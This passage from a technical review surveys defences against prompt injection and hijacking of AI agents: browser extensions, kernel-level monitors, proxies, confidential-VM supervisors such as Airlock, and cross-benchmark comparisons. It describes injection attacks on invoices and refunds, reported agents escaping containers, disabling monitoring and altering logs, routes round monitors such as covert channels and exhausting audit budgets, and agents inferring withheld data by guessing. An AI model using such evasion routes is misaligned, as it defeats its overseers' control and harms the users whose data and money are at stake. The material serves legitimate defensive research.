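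The models also chose policies fairly reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the right set for 148 of 149 shopping tasks. On the 32 tasks that also required a value, such as a price limit, it got everything right in 31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26. In a separate timing test on GitLab, the extension slowed browsing by 7% with a 100-entry sitemap and 15% with 300 entries. Users would hardly notice this delay because they already have to wait for the agent's model to respond.

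Getting good sitemaps may be harder. Meng and colleagues wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent may be no safer than without CELLMATE. COBRA, the planning system that also checks web requests, has the same difficulty with sites that nobody has described. CELLMATE also doesn't yet interpret WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

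Google's restrictions on Chrome's agent are coarser. Meng and colleagues describe Agent Origin Sets, which control access by origin (roughly, by website) and give the agent either read-only or read-write permission. An invoice agent might be able to read the mail site but act only on the bank's. That would stop it from emailing files to a stranger, but the feature would not limit what it did at the bank. Separation within a page is also a concern, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome's agent could read frames belonging to other sites.

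### From a command to its effects

AgentSentinel deals with hidden effects by monitoring what programs do after they start. It places 16 probes in Linux to detect new processes, file access and network connections. When a probe detects a sensitive operation, AgentSentinel suspends the process until an audit finishes. In Hu and colleagues' test, fixed rules settled 56% of these audits, stored verdicts settled 14%, and a language model decided the remaining 30%. The model used a summary of the task and the chain of programs that led to the operation.

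The auditor can interpret some clicks from their effects. If the agent clicks an icon and a browser starts, the auditor can infer that the click fits a request to open a web page. This wouldn't work for a click on the bank's confirm button, because it starts no program.

Across 60 attack scenarios and four models from 2025 or earlier, AgentSentinel defended successfully in 79.6% of cases on average. Without the system events, the same auditing approach succeeded in 29.2%, which is strong evidence that the agent's commands alone don't give the auditor enough information. Success also varied widely by model, from 61.7% for GPT-4 Turbo to 96.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

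In the test setup, AgentSentinel didn't suspend processes more than a few levels below the agent in the process tree, and Hu and colleagues traced missed attacks to this limit. AgentSentinel also stops enforcing rules on a process that has used up its time allowance for audits, so that long checks don't make tools fail. An attacker might be able to use up that time deliberately.

ActPlane needs no language model at the moment of decision. It compiles rules into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, through a mechanism called eBPF. In plain words, one rule could be:

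```
block  connect(outside address)  if the process carries the "secrets" label
```

A process gets a label when it reads a secrets file, and it passes that label to anything it writes. Another program that reads the output gets the label too, so splitting a theft between several scripts doesn't remove it. Rules can also depend on the order of events. For example, a rule can forbid a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

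Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 114 recorded violations of project rules. The agent eventually complied in 86 of them, compared with 38 to 44 under three tool-level methods. Those methods caught almost no violations when another program concealed the forbidden action. ActPlane's explanation to the agent mattered as much as detection. Without it, the same kernel engine still detected three-quarters of the violations, but the agent complied in only 27. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 recordings in which the agent had followed the rules, mostly because a model had written a rule too broadly.

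In a separate safety test of 361 tasks, ActPlane reduced the number with unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The result is weaker evidence about injection than it looks, because the tasks themselves called for something harmful and a model wrote the rules after reading them. In an injection attack, a user might ask an agent to pay an invoice, and an email might then tell the agent to steal files. A model writing rules from the user's request would have no warning of that attack.

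Tether goes further and tries each command out before letting it change anything:

1. The command runs in a disposable layer over the file system, while a proxy holds its outgoing web requests.
2. Tether records the program's calls to the operating system and translates them into a few general actions, such as copying or uploading a file.
3. A policy engine checks those actions. If they pass, the file changes become permanent and the requests go out. If not, Tether discards them.

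The engine keeps a label σ for each file. When a program copies file s to file d, the engine sets:

σ(d) = σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

loc(d) is the label of the destination folder, and ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as strict as both. In the inventory example, the report starts as public, so the first upload passes. The copy makes the report sensitive, so the engine blocks the second upload.

Tether's engine runs in Lean, the proof language that Agenra also uses. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy for any sequence of actions, including that data marked secret never leaves the local network. The proofs begin after step 2, so they don't cover mistakes in the translation. An automated attacker succeeded in 40% of runs against an early version, partly because the translation missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, the rate was zero,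 though on only ten tasks.

On recordings of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. But the comparison covers only recordings whose actions Tether can model, which excludes attacks that used databases or background processes and attacks that put harmful code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues had also refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether would probably make more errors in a new setting.

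Some false alarms are hard to avoid at this level. A search through a folder opens every file in it, including secret ones, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them all. False alarms of this kind caused 17 of the 74 interruptions.

### What each system costs and trusts

All five systems depend on the operating system working correctly. The table lists what else each one needs.

| System | What it checks | Added time | What else must work correctly |
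|---|---|---|---|
| CSAgent | The function behind each proposed action | Under 5% on two benchmarks, 48.5% on AgentDojo | Agent runtime, applications, model-written rules |
| AgentSentinel | Process, file and network events | No reliable measurement | Tracer, auditing model, task information from the runtime |
| ActPlane | The same kinds of event, plus their order and the flow of data | 1.9% to 8.4% | Kernel engine, rules loaded before the agent starts |
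| Tether | Each command's system calls and web requests | Not measured, but tracing slowed the tests | Tracer, file layer, proxy, translation of system calls, Lean software |
| CELLMATE | Web requests from the agent's browser session | 7% to 15% on browsing | Browser, other extensions, sitemaps and policies |

CSAgent's service runs outside the agent, but it checks an action only if the runtime requests permission first. This is a serious weakness, because a compromised runtime could skip the request. ActPlane enforces its rules without needing a request. The agent can add restrictions for itself and its subagents, but it can't loosen the rules loaded before it started.

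CELLMATE assumes that no other extension interferes with web requests, although malicious extensions have repeatedly taken over browser agents. Meng and colleagues suggest that administrators could block other extensions, or that browser makers could build the check into the browser.

### The invoice at this level

Zhou and Zhang give a condition that helps explain where low-level rules fall short. Put simply, controls preserve a user's permission only if:

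effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the user approved

The user approved one payment to the supplier. A sandbox that lets the browser connect to the bank also allows a payment to the thief, so it fails the condition.

In case A, the sandbox stops an upload to an unknown server. The email could instead contain instructions for the agent to send the files from the user's own mail account, over a connection the sandbox permits. ActPlane could block this if somebody had marked the files as confidential. But the label would stay with the browser process that read them, so a broad rule against outside connections could then also block the payment. CELLMATE could allow the agent to read mail but not send it, if the mail site had a suitable sitemap.

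Checks on system calls alone cannot detect the payment in Case B, because the browser encrypts it before the kernel handles it. Tether's proxy could in principle read the request, but the prototype decrypts traffic only for simulated sites. If CSAgent kept treating email as untrusted, it would probably stop the payment and ask the user, but it would need rules for the bank's interface.

CELLMATE is better placed because it inspects requests inside the browser, before they are encrypted. If the bank's sitemap identified the account number, the company could write a policy that compares it with the supplier records. The extension would then block a payment to the thief's account even if the attacker fully controlled the model. However, CELLMATE assumes that the agent can act only inside web pages. An agent that can also run commands might contact the bank through another program, so the company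 would also need a sandbox that makes the browser the agent's only route to the network.

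## Enforcement in an isolated trusted component

A sandbox can restrict an agent's network access to the browser, but it usually runs on the same machine as the agent. An agent that gains control of the machine can turn off the sandbox, copy any passwords stored on the machine and delete the log of its actions. If it controls the kernel, it can also disable kernel-level rules.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) reports that agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines, and that some have disabled monitoring and altered logs to conceal their actions. Several recent designs therefore keep the rules, credentials and log out of the agent's reach. The simplest approach puts a proxy in front of the company's services. A stronger one runs the checks in a separate process or container, and the strongest relies on the processor to block the agent's access to them.

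### A boundary around the tools

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, or OBPE, which the software company Redpanda Data developed for agents that work with business records. A proxy sits between the agent and the services it uses, and only the proxy has the credentials for those services. Suppose an agent asks an issue tracker for a list of open issues:

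1. The platform that runs the agent tells the proxy which agent is calling. The agent can't supply this information itself, so it can't borrow another agent's permissions.
2. A connector, which is software written for that service, translates the call into an action, a resource and a set of fields.
3. The proxy compares the call with its policies, then allows it, denies it or holds it for an outside decision. It can also narrow an allowed call, for example to a single project.
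4. The proxy sends the narrowed call to the issue tracker and receives the response.
5. Before the agent receives anything, the proxy removes forbidden records and fields and masks text that looks like a password or another secret.

The last step is unusual because most policy engines check only what the agent sends. If a secret never enters the model's input, an injected instruction can't make it copy the secret out.

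The owner of the data writes one policy, which sets the most that any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent can write a second policy that restricts it further but can't add permissions. If T(P) is the set of exchanges that policy P allows, counting both the call and the data that comes back, OBPE guarantees:

T(owner's policy with agent's policy) ⊆ T(owner's policy)

Millstone and colleagues prove this for a formal model of the system. The proof assumes that the connector is correct and that the agent cannot bypass the proxy.

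The evaluation of OBPE covered 71 tasks in simulated versions of the work-tracking services Jira and ServiceNow, with agents based on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the model's input, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through. A language model judged whether the agent had done the user's task.

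| Share of trials | No data-handling rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the model's input | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| User's task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

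The fall in the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2% overstates the harm that OBPE prevented. Most of the failures without it were exposures, where data reached the model but went no further. Forbidden changes, which are closer to what most people would call a successful attack, fell from 5.5% to zero. Some scenarios also had more variants than others. When every scenario counts equally, the overall failure rate falls by 41 percentage points.

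The prompt rules made the agents more discreet in their answers but hardly changed what they read. Adding a second model to review the agent's replies didn't help much either, because the reviewer acted after the data had arrived. With a reviewer, 58.6% of the Sonnet trials still failed. OBPE also reduced failures when an attacking model adapted its requests over as many as 15 turns, from 74.9% of runs to 0.9%, though the attacker had no information about OBPE's policy.

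The agents fulfilled fewer tasks with OBPE partly because 12 of the 71 tasks required something the policy forbids or holds for approval. In 54 others, the proxy was supposed to trim the exchange and let the work continue, and the agents fulfilled 71.7% of those. The remaining five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to show how often OBPE would disrupt ordinary work.

OBPE protects only the calls that pass through it, and an agent that can run commands might reach the same service another way. The connector also needs a definition of each response's structure, and Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared one. For an agent that clicks through a website, somebody would presumably have to write a connector for the site's own web requests.

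### A separate supervisor

Closing the other routes requires control over everything that leaves the agent's sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes an open-source runtime that sends all of an agent's network traffic through a program called the supervisor.

NVIDIA has moved the supervisor further from the agent. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a child process with fewer permissions. An agent that escaped those restrictions would have been in the same sandbox as the supervisor.

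The supervisor now runs separately from the agent. A small program called the broker runs alongside the agent, intercepts each attempt to open a connection and forwards it to the supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that the broker and supervisor can run in separate containers, and that an outer barrier blocks every other network path out of the agent's container.

The supervisor denies any connection that the policy doesn't permit. For some kinds of traffic, it can also let an agent read from a service but not write to it. According to NVIDIA, operators can change the network rules while the agent runs, but the file and process rules lock when the sandbox starts.

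OpenShell also keeps real passwords and access keys away from the agent. The agent uses meaningless placeholder strings, which the supervisor replaces with the real keys when a request is going to an approved destination. A hijacked agent that sends its keys to a stranger therefore gives away only placeholders, but it can still make any request the policy allows with the real keys.

Placeholders work best for keys that a program sends with each request. They are less suited to an agent that logs in to websites, because a site normally responds to a login with a session cookie, which the browser on the agent's side would store. Anyone who stole the cookie could use the account until the session expired.

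Separate containers also normally share the host's kernel. If an agent escapes from its container and takes over the host, it can reach the supervisor in the other container.

### Isolation by the processor

A trusted execution environment is an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones use these environments to protect biometric checks and cryptographic keys, and cloud providers offer them as "confidential computing". A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine that runs entirely inside a trusted execution environment.

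These environments also support attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of which software it loaded. A remote party can check that evidence before trusting the machine with secrets.

Companies usually put software in a confidential virtual machine to protect it from whoever runs the server. This doesn't protect anyone from an untrustworthy agent inside the virtual machine, and a supervisor running alongside the agent is still exposed to it. The design therefore needs a second barrier between the agent and its supervisor.

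*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which puts that barrier inside a single confidential virtual machine. Omega uses a feature of AMD processors that assigns privilege levels to software and prevents lower levels from accessing the memory of higher ones. A trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the policy engine and the log at the middle level, and the agents at the lowest. Agents can't access the network directly, so they have to go through the middle level to call a tool or contact another agent. Many agents share one virtual machine because starting separate confidential ones would take about 18 seconds per agent.

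Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, which succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without Omega's policies and never with them. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for each model request. One attack used argument tampering, as in case B, to inflate a payment the user had requested. Omega's policy required the user to confirm every transfer, and they counted this as a successful defence. In practice, it would work only if the user noticed the wrong amount.

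The test is also weak evidence for the hardware design, because the prototype didn't include the privilege levels and the results don't show whether a hijacked agent could reach Omega's policy engine and change a rule. Bodea and colleagues had written a suitable policy for each attack, so the results mainly show that the engine can enforce the right rule when it has one.

### Two requests through Airlock

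Airlock, from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses two confidential virtual machines. The agent and its tools run in the workload machine. The supervisor, policies, credentials and logging software run in the Airlock machine. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that an attacker controls everything in the workload machine, including its kernel, and that the host's operating system may be helping the attacker.

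The workload machine has no network card or disk that it can use on its own. It has two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and software in the Airlock machine handles every request to them. The two machines exchange data through shared memory that the host can't read. Trusted firmware beneath both machines sets up this memory and prevents the workload from sharing any memory with the host.

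Suppose the invoice agent fetches an email from the company's mail service, which requires an access token:

1. The agent tries to open a connection. The broker in the workload machine catches the attempt and forwards it through the shared memory to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of request with the network policy. If the policy doesn't permit them, the request goes no further.
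3. The logging software records the connection and sends the record to a ledger outside the machine. A new encrypted connection can't open until the ledger confirms that it has the record.
4. The supervisor replaces the agent's placeholder with the real token, sends the request through the Airlock machine's network card and passes the response back.

An attacker who takes over the broker can forge requests, but the supervisor applies the same checks to them.

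The agent then saves the invoice in its working folder:

1. The workload's kernel turns the save into a file request and places it in the shared memory.
2. A policy engine in the Airlock machine checks whether the agent may write to that path.
3. If it may, a file server in the Airlock machine writes the file. The server works only within the folder it shares with the workload, and it refuses to follow links that lead outside.
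4. The logging software records the access, but the agent doesn't have to wait for the ledger.

The file rules apply to particular user accounts, and the policy engine relies on the workload's kernel to report which account made a request. An attacker who controls the kernel could presumably claim to be the administrator. The attacker would then be subject to the administrator's file rules, which may allow more than the rules the user set for the agent.

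### A log the agent can't rewrite

Each record in Airlock's log includes a hash of the previous record. Altering a record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy stored in the next record. An attacker who controlled the entire log could recalculate all the hashes, so Airlock sends each batch of records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that adds new entries but never changes or deletes old ones.

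An attacker who later takes over the Airlock machine couldn't erase entries already in the ledger, but could erase the last few seconds of file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests. When a batch has too many records to fit in one ledger entry, the entry includes only a count of those left out. An attacker could delete those records but couldn't hide that they had existed. When the agent is idle, the logging software still writes a record every ten seconds, so a long gap in the records is a warning sign.

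The log has less detail than an investigator might want. For network traffic, it records the connections and their destinations but not what the agent sent. It also combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record.

### What attestation can establish

When the two virtual machines start, the firmware hashes each one's initial software. Each machine's configuration identifies the other by its hash, and the firmware connects them only if the hashes match and the configurations agree. The Airlock machine can then provide signed evidence of its own software, the workload it is paired with and the workload's isolation from the host.

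The log begins with this evidence, which ties later records to the software that wrote them. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use it to confirm that a request came from an agent confined by Airlock under a known policy.

But the evidence covers only the software as it started, so it can't show that nobody has compromised the Airlock machine since, or that the agent is behaving honestly. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting behaviour as well. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a high-performance computing cluster satisfy constraints derived from the agent's authorised job. A verifier would learn more from this, provided that somebody can specify in advance what the job allows.

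### The cost of Airlock

Airlock needs processors that support Arm's version of confidential virtual machines, and none was commercially available when Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype. They measured the prototype's speed on a cheap development board, the Radxa Rock 5B+, using software to imitate the missing hardware.

| Measurement | Effect of Airlock |
|---|---|
| Socket throughput between the agent's side and the supervisor | 51% to 70% lower |
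| Round trip for very short messages | 12% faster |
| Most file operations | Up to 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | 2.5 times the delay |
| Whole agent task, without the external log | 7% longer |
| Whole agent task, with the external log | 11% longer |

The large drop in throughput had little effect on how long tasks took because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Across 12 tasks with six runs each, the average time rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4 without the log and 95.0 with it. Most of the time the log added came from new encrypted connections, each of which waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger. An agent that moved large files over the network would probably slow down much more.

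The comparison system already ran in a confidential virtual machine, so these figures exclude the overhead of moving from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one. Abdollahi and colleagues expect Airlock to run faster on real hardware, but tests on the board can't confirm this. They measured only speed and didn't check whether the agents' outputs were correct. They based their security claims on an analysis of the design.

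Intel and AMD already sell processors that support confidential virtual machines, but Abdollahi and colleagues say that adapting Airlock to these processors would require the two companies' cooperation.

### What has to work correctly

Airlock's trusted computing base includes:

- the processor and its isolation features
- the firmware beneath the two virtual machines, including Airlock's additions
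- the Airlock machine's kernel
- the supervisor, policy engines, device software and logging software in that machine

The log's protection also depends on the external ledger. The guarantee holds even if the agent, the broker, the workload's kernel and the host's operating system are all hostile.

Airlock adds only 629 lines of code to the firmware, but the Airlock machine runs a complete Linux kernel, so the whole system is far too large to verify in full and does not count as a reference monitor. It still gives a hijacked agent much less to attack, because the agent can reach the trusted software only through a few narrow channels.

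### Flaws and hidden channels

The hardware may have flaws of its own. In *KingsGuard*, Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to assume that trusted execution environments and the code inside them have no vulnerabilities. They list 12 published attacks and flaws that could leak protected data. Most involve bugs in the isolated software, which its developers could fix. Others come from the chip, such as a register in Apple's M1 that two programs could use to communicate covertly. The KingsGuard design tracks sensitive data in hardware to stop such leaks, which reduces speed by about 6%. It doesn't prevent leaks through timing unless designers combine it with other defences.

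The M1 register is an example of a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant for communication. Airlock's workload still has to contact the host to read certain device settings. A hijacked agent could encode data in the content or timing of those contacts, and a malicious host could pass the data on without any check or log entry. Side channels are similar, except that the victim leaks information unintentionally, for example through how long a calculation takes. Airlock reduces these opportunities but doesn't eliminate them. However, an agent that found a hidden route to the network would have no real credentials to send.

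### Correct enforcement, bad outcome

Airlock and OBPE can't correct a mistaken policy any more than other policy engines can.

Isolating the agent also doesn't make the services it uses safe. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that protecting one component of an agent doesn't automatically protect the memory services and tools it connects to. Airlock's guarantees explicitly exclude the misuse of permitted services, so an agent allowed to post to a company's website can still post something harmful there.

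Hiding data doesn't always prevent an agent from working it out. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the final answer contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents had reconstructed the address from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why they wouldn't disclose it.

In a separate trial, the agent couldn't read the email field but could still filter records by it. It guessed repeatedly and used the number of matching records to learn about the hidden addresses. The proxy had withheld the field as instructed, and the automatic checks recorded no failure. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts or limiting repeated queries, but they tested neither.

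### The invoice behind the wall

In case A, Airlock blocks the transfer if the stranger's server isn't on the list of permitted destinations. This holds even if the attacker has taken over the agent's whole virtual machine. The file rules also help, because an agent that can open only its invoice folder can't send the user's other files.

As with an ordinary sandbox, the agent could still send the files out through the company's own mail service, unless the policy lets it read mail but not send it.

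In case B, the payment goes through if the policy permits payments to the bank, because the supervisor checks the destination and the type of request but not the account number. The log will prove that the agent contacted the bank, without revealing which account number it used.

A proxy like OBPE could stop case B if the bank offered payments as a typed tool. The connector would identify the account number, and the owner's policy could hold any payment to an account missing from the supplier records. Airlock could make that proxy the agent's only route to the bank. A person would approve or reject held payments through a channel the agent can't read or forge, which would prevent the fake approvals seen in the browser attacks. The public version of OBPE can hold a payment but can't send it after approval, so for now someone would have to pay a genuine new supplier by hand. Only Redpanda's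 private production system sends approved payments.

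## The defence designs tested against each other

Most results so far come from people testing their own defence on models, tasks and attacks they chose. If one paper reports an attack success rate of 1% and another reports 5%, the difference is weak evidence that the first design is better. A few studies have tested several defences under the same conditions, and some well-known designs did much worse there than in their original papers.

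### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around tasks that the agent can't complete from the user's request alone. They tested eight defences on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Four change the text the model receives: delimiters, paraphrasing, extra instructions, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. The other four constrain or check the agent's actions: a filter that limits the available tools, Task Shield (a model that checks whether each action serves the user's task), MELON, and Progent.

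| What the user asks for | What the attacker changes | Result with Progent and MELON |
|---|---|---|
| A particular tool | The agent calls a different tool | Attack success near zero |
| An action that uses a value from an earlier result | The value, such as an account number | Little improvement |
| One action if a condition holds, another if not | The apparent condition | Little improvement |
| A calculation, such as finding the lowest price | The agent's reasoning about the numbers | Little improvement |
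| Following the instructions in a document | The document includes a harmful instruction | Attack success near zero |

The two defences stopped attacks that required an unauthorised action. They did poorly against attacks that corrupted the reasons for a legitimate action. Wang and colleagues also report that attacks on conditions and calculations succeeded less than 50% of the time with defences and more than 70% without. That would be a real reduction, but attacks would still succeed often.

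With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even without an attack, so some of its apparent security probably came from how little it did. The four text-based defences preserved the agent's usefulness but barely improved its security.

Task Shield took 311% of the undefended agent's time and MELON took 192%, because both make extra model calls. Progent took 79%, but this may be partly because blocked tasks end early. Time per completed task would be a fairer measure.

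Wang and colleagues think these results support their argument that older benchmarks reward defences for discarding outside content. They judged that the defences in 34 of the 41 papers they reviewed couldn't support tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds.

This criticism is fair for many published results but a little harsh on AgentDojo, since some of its tasks do depend on outside content, as FIDES's losses in banking showed. AgentPI's use of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, is also a serious limitation. *AgentDyn* (2026), the benchmark on which CaMeL completed no tasks, also focuses on whether defences remain usable. *AgentDyn* acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models.

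### Removing the text or checking the action

The most informative comparison, *Beyond Instruction Override* by Zhang and colleagues, uses newer models and attacks that resemble case B. It tests seven defences on five models, with 90 cases set in a company office, a software project and an online marketplace. The attackers are people who would normally write to these systems, such as vendors and buyers, and don't know exactly what the user has asked for.

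In the earlier refund case, the agent has to settle the dispute whether or not anyone attacks it. The attacker only wants a larger refund than the order record allows, and might ask for that amount directly in the planted text, invent a refund policy, or misstate what the order record means. For each case, the researchers wrote up to six kinds of attack like these, all aimed at the same harmful result. They ran each attack once against every combination of model and defence, which gave 1,433 attacked runs per combination.

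| Defence | Attack success, GLM-5 | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, mean of five models | Tasks completed without attack, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 11.8% | 8.1% | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwiching | 9.8% | 4.7% | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT's cleaner alone | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT with its action rules | 6.6% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 88.9% |
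| Progent | 12.6% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.1% | 5.7% | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

ARGUS allows an action that changes something only if the user's request, or content it doesn't consider suspicious, supports that action.

DRIFT's cleaner, which strips suspicious text from tool results, offered the best balance of security and utility. Adding DRIFT's action rules reduced utility by nine percentage points without further lowering the attack success rate. Progent lowered the attack success rate by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 4.0 points to an increase of 0.6), and the agent completed far fewer tasks with it.

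Data from GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.5 help explain these results. DRIFT's cleaner alone completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure, because such text reads like ordinary evidence. The misleading text that got through influenced the agents about as often as it did without a defence. When the researchers rewrote the attacks to evade a separate detector, direct requests generally remained easier to catch than false facts.

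The cleaner did much better than the action rules. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, the two agents made 173 harmful calls under Progent or the full version of DRIFT, and the rules blocked 11. All 11 blocks came from checks on arguments, and none from checks on which tool the agent was using.

### Why the rules had so little to work with

Suppose a model writes rules for the refund task from the user's request. The rules have to allow the refund tool because the agent needs it. They can require the amount to be a number, but they can't specify $899.99, because the request doesn't contain that figure. The agent finds $899.99 in the order record and $1,074.99 in the buyer's complaint. Refunding either amount satisfies the rules, because it uses the expected tool at the expected point in the task.

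A useful rule would require the amount to match the order record. Zhang and colleagues recommend a general form of this rule, in which the agent can take each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. In their version of CaMeL, which worked this way, they wrote the policies and decided which fields of each tool's results to trust. Attacks almost never succeeded, but the agent completed only about one task in eight. An agent that completes few refunds has few chances to pay a wrong one, so the 1.3% probably overstates how much the rules themselves achieved.

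*CapLite* (2026) provides another estimate of how much argument checks reduce task completion. This design for small models fixes the plan in advance and accepts an important argument only if it matches something in the user's request. Without that check, the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks when not under attack, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The full design completed only 25.6% of tasks, so the check prevented a substantial share of the tasks the agents could otherwise have completed.

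A much simpler measure, a system prompt explaining which sources to trust in each setting, reduced the mean attack success rate from 17.0% to 8.9%. With this prompt, the agents completed 99.3% of tasks when not under attack. The researchers warn that the prompt may work less well elsewhere because it stated the same principles they had used to build the test cases. An adaptive attacker would also probably succeed more often than these fixed attacks did.

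The undefended results may also be optimistic, because the user's request always settled the disputed decision or named a record or procedure that did. When the agents explicitly resisted an attack, they cited that authority about 99% of the time. A bare request such as "pay this invoice" gives the agent no such authority to cite.

### One defence in four tests

Progent's results show how much the choice of test matters.

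| Test | Model | Attack success, without and with Progent | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, by Progent's designers | GPT-4o | 39.9%, then 1.0% | About the same |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, in *NOMOS* (2026) | A 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model | 46.5%, then 5.6% | Down 16.7 percentage points |
| Task tampering | Mean of five models | 17.0%, then 15.4% | Down 20.4 percentage points |
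| AgentPI | GPT-4o-mini | Near zero for two of the five attack types | Below 30% |

Progent works well against attacks that add an action, which is the usual kind in AgentDojo. It does little against attacks that change a value inside an action the task needs. The loss of utility was also larger in the outside tests, which may be partly because models wrote the policies. *NOMOS* reports that Progent's public code reproduces only the version with automatically written policies, not the one with human review.

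*NOMOS* promotes a rival to Progent that turns a written policy into fixed rules and makes no model calls while the agent works. Under attack, the agent completed 67.4% of the banking tasks with these rules, more than it did with Progent. A model that writes new rules for every request will sometimes make them too narrow for the task.

### A filter and a policy on a live machine

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested agents on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The agents ran in OpenClaw and faced 169 attacks, each attempted once. The attacker's goals included stealing files, disabling the firewall and transferring money. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

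The route an attack took mattered more than the model it targeted. All 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded against all five models, while emailed attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user. A model trained to rank the user above outside content can't apply that ranking correctly if the runtime mislabels the source of a message.

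The researchers then added two layers to the GPT-5.3-Codex agent. The first compares incoming text with known injection patterns. The second checks each proposed action, including its arguments and earlier events in the session, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. The researchers supplemented the standard rules with seven they wrote themselves, including one that protects the wallet's recovery information. The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero.

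In 123 ordinary tasks, the policy sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. These nine interruptions affected only 1% of calls, but they affected 7% of tasks if each occurred in a different task. Many of the tools in these tasks weren't covered by the seven special rules, so stricter policies would probably cause more interruptions.

The zero result is good evidence that simple rules can stop known dangerous actions. But Zhao and colleagues had tailored the rules to the attacks in their benchmark, and they count an attack as stopped when the policy refers the action to a person, who might still approve it. They also didn't test the layers separately, so the result doesn't show whether the text filter helped. All five of the attacker's goals required an unwanted action, as in case A, so the result doesn't conflict with Progent's failure on task tampering.

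### Adding one layer at a time

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured the layers separately. They generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks and 555 were legitimate. The rest were harmless in intent but exceeded the requester's permissions. They started with ordinary access control, which gives each role a list of permitted tools.

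| Controls in place | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions by role | 67.4% | 0% |
| Also keeps each organisation's data separate | 72.3% | 0% |
| Also applies further policy rules and a risk score | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| Also checks credentials, the software's attestation report, or both | 75.3% | 4.7% |

Most of the improvement came from a basic rule that many companies already have. The more elaborate policy engine stopped another 25 attacks but denied 26 legitimate requests. A stricter risk threshold would have stopped 92 more attacks and denied 77 more legitimate requests.

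The last step stopped only eight more attacks, but that number depends on the mix of attacks the researchers chose to generate. Those eight used forged or transferred credentials and satisfied every other rule, so ordinary policy checks would not have caught them. When Ali and colleagues generated bad credentials and altered software independently, each check caught cases that the other missed.

The experiment used no real model and only simulated the isolation layer, so it doesn't show how well isolation contains a hijacked agent. Some attack types were certain to fail because the researchers had defined them as breaking one of the rules. None of the added layers made much difference to memory poisoning, which still succeeded 57.9% of the time with every layer switched on.

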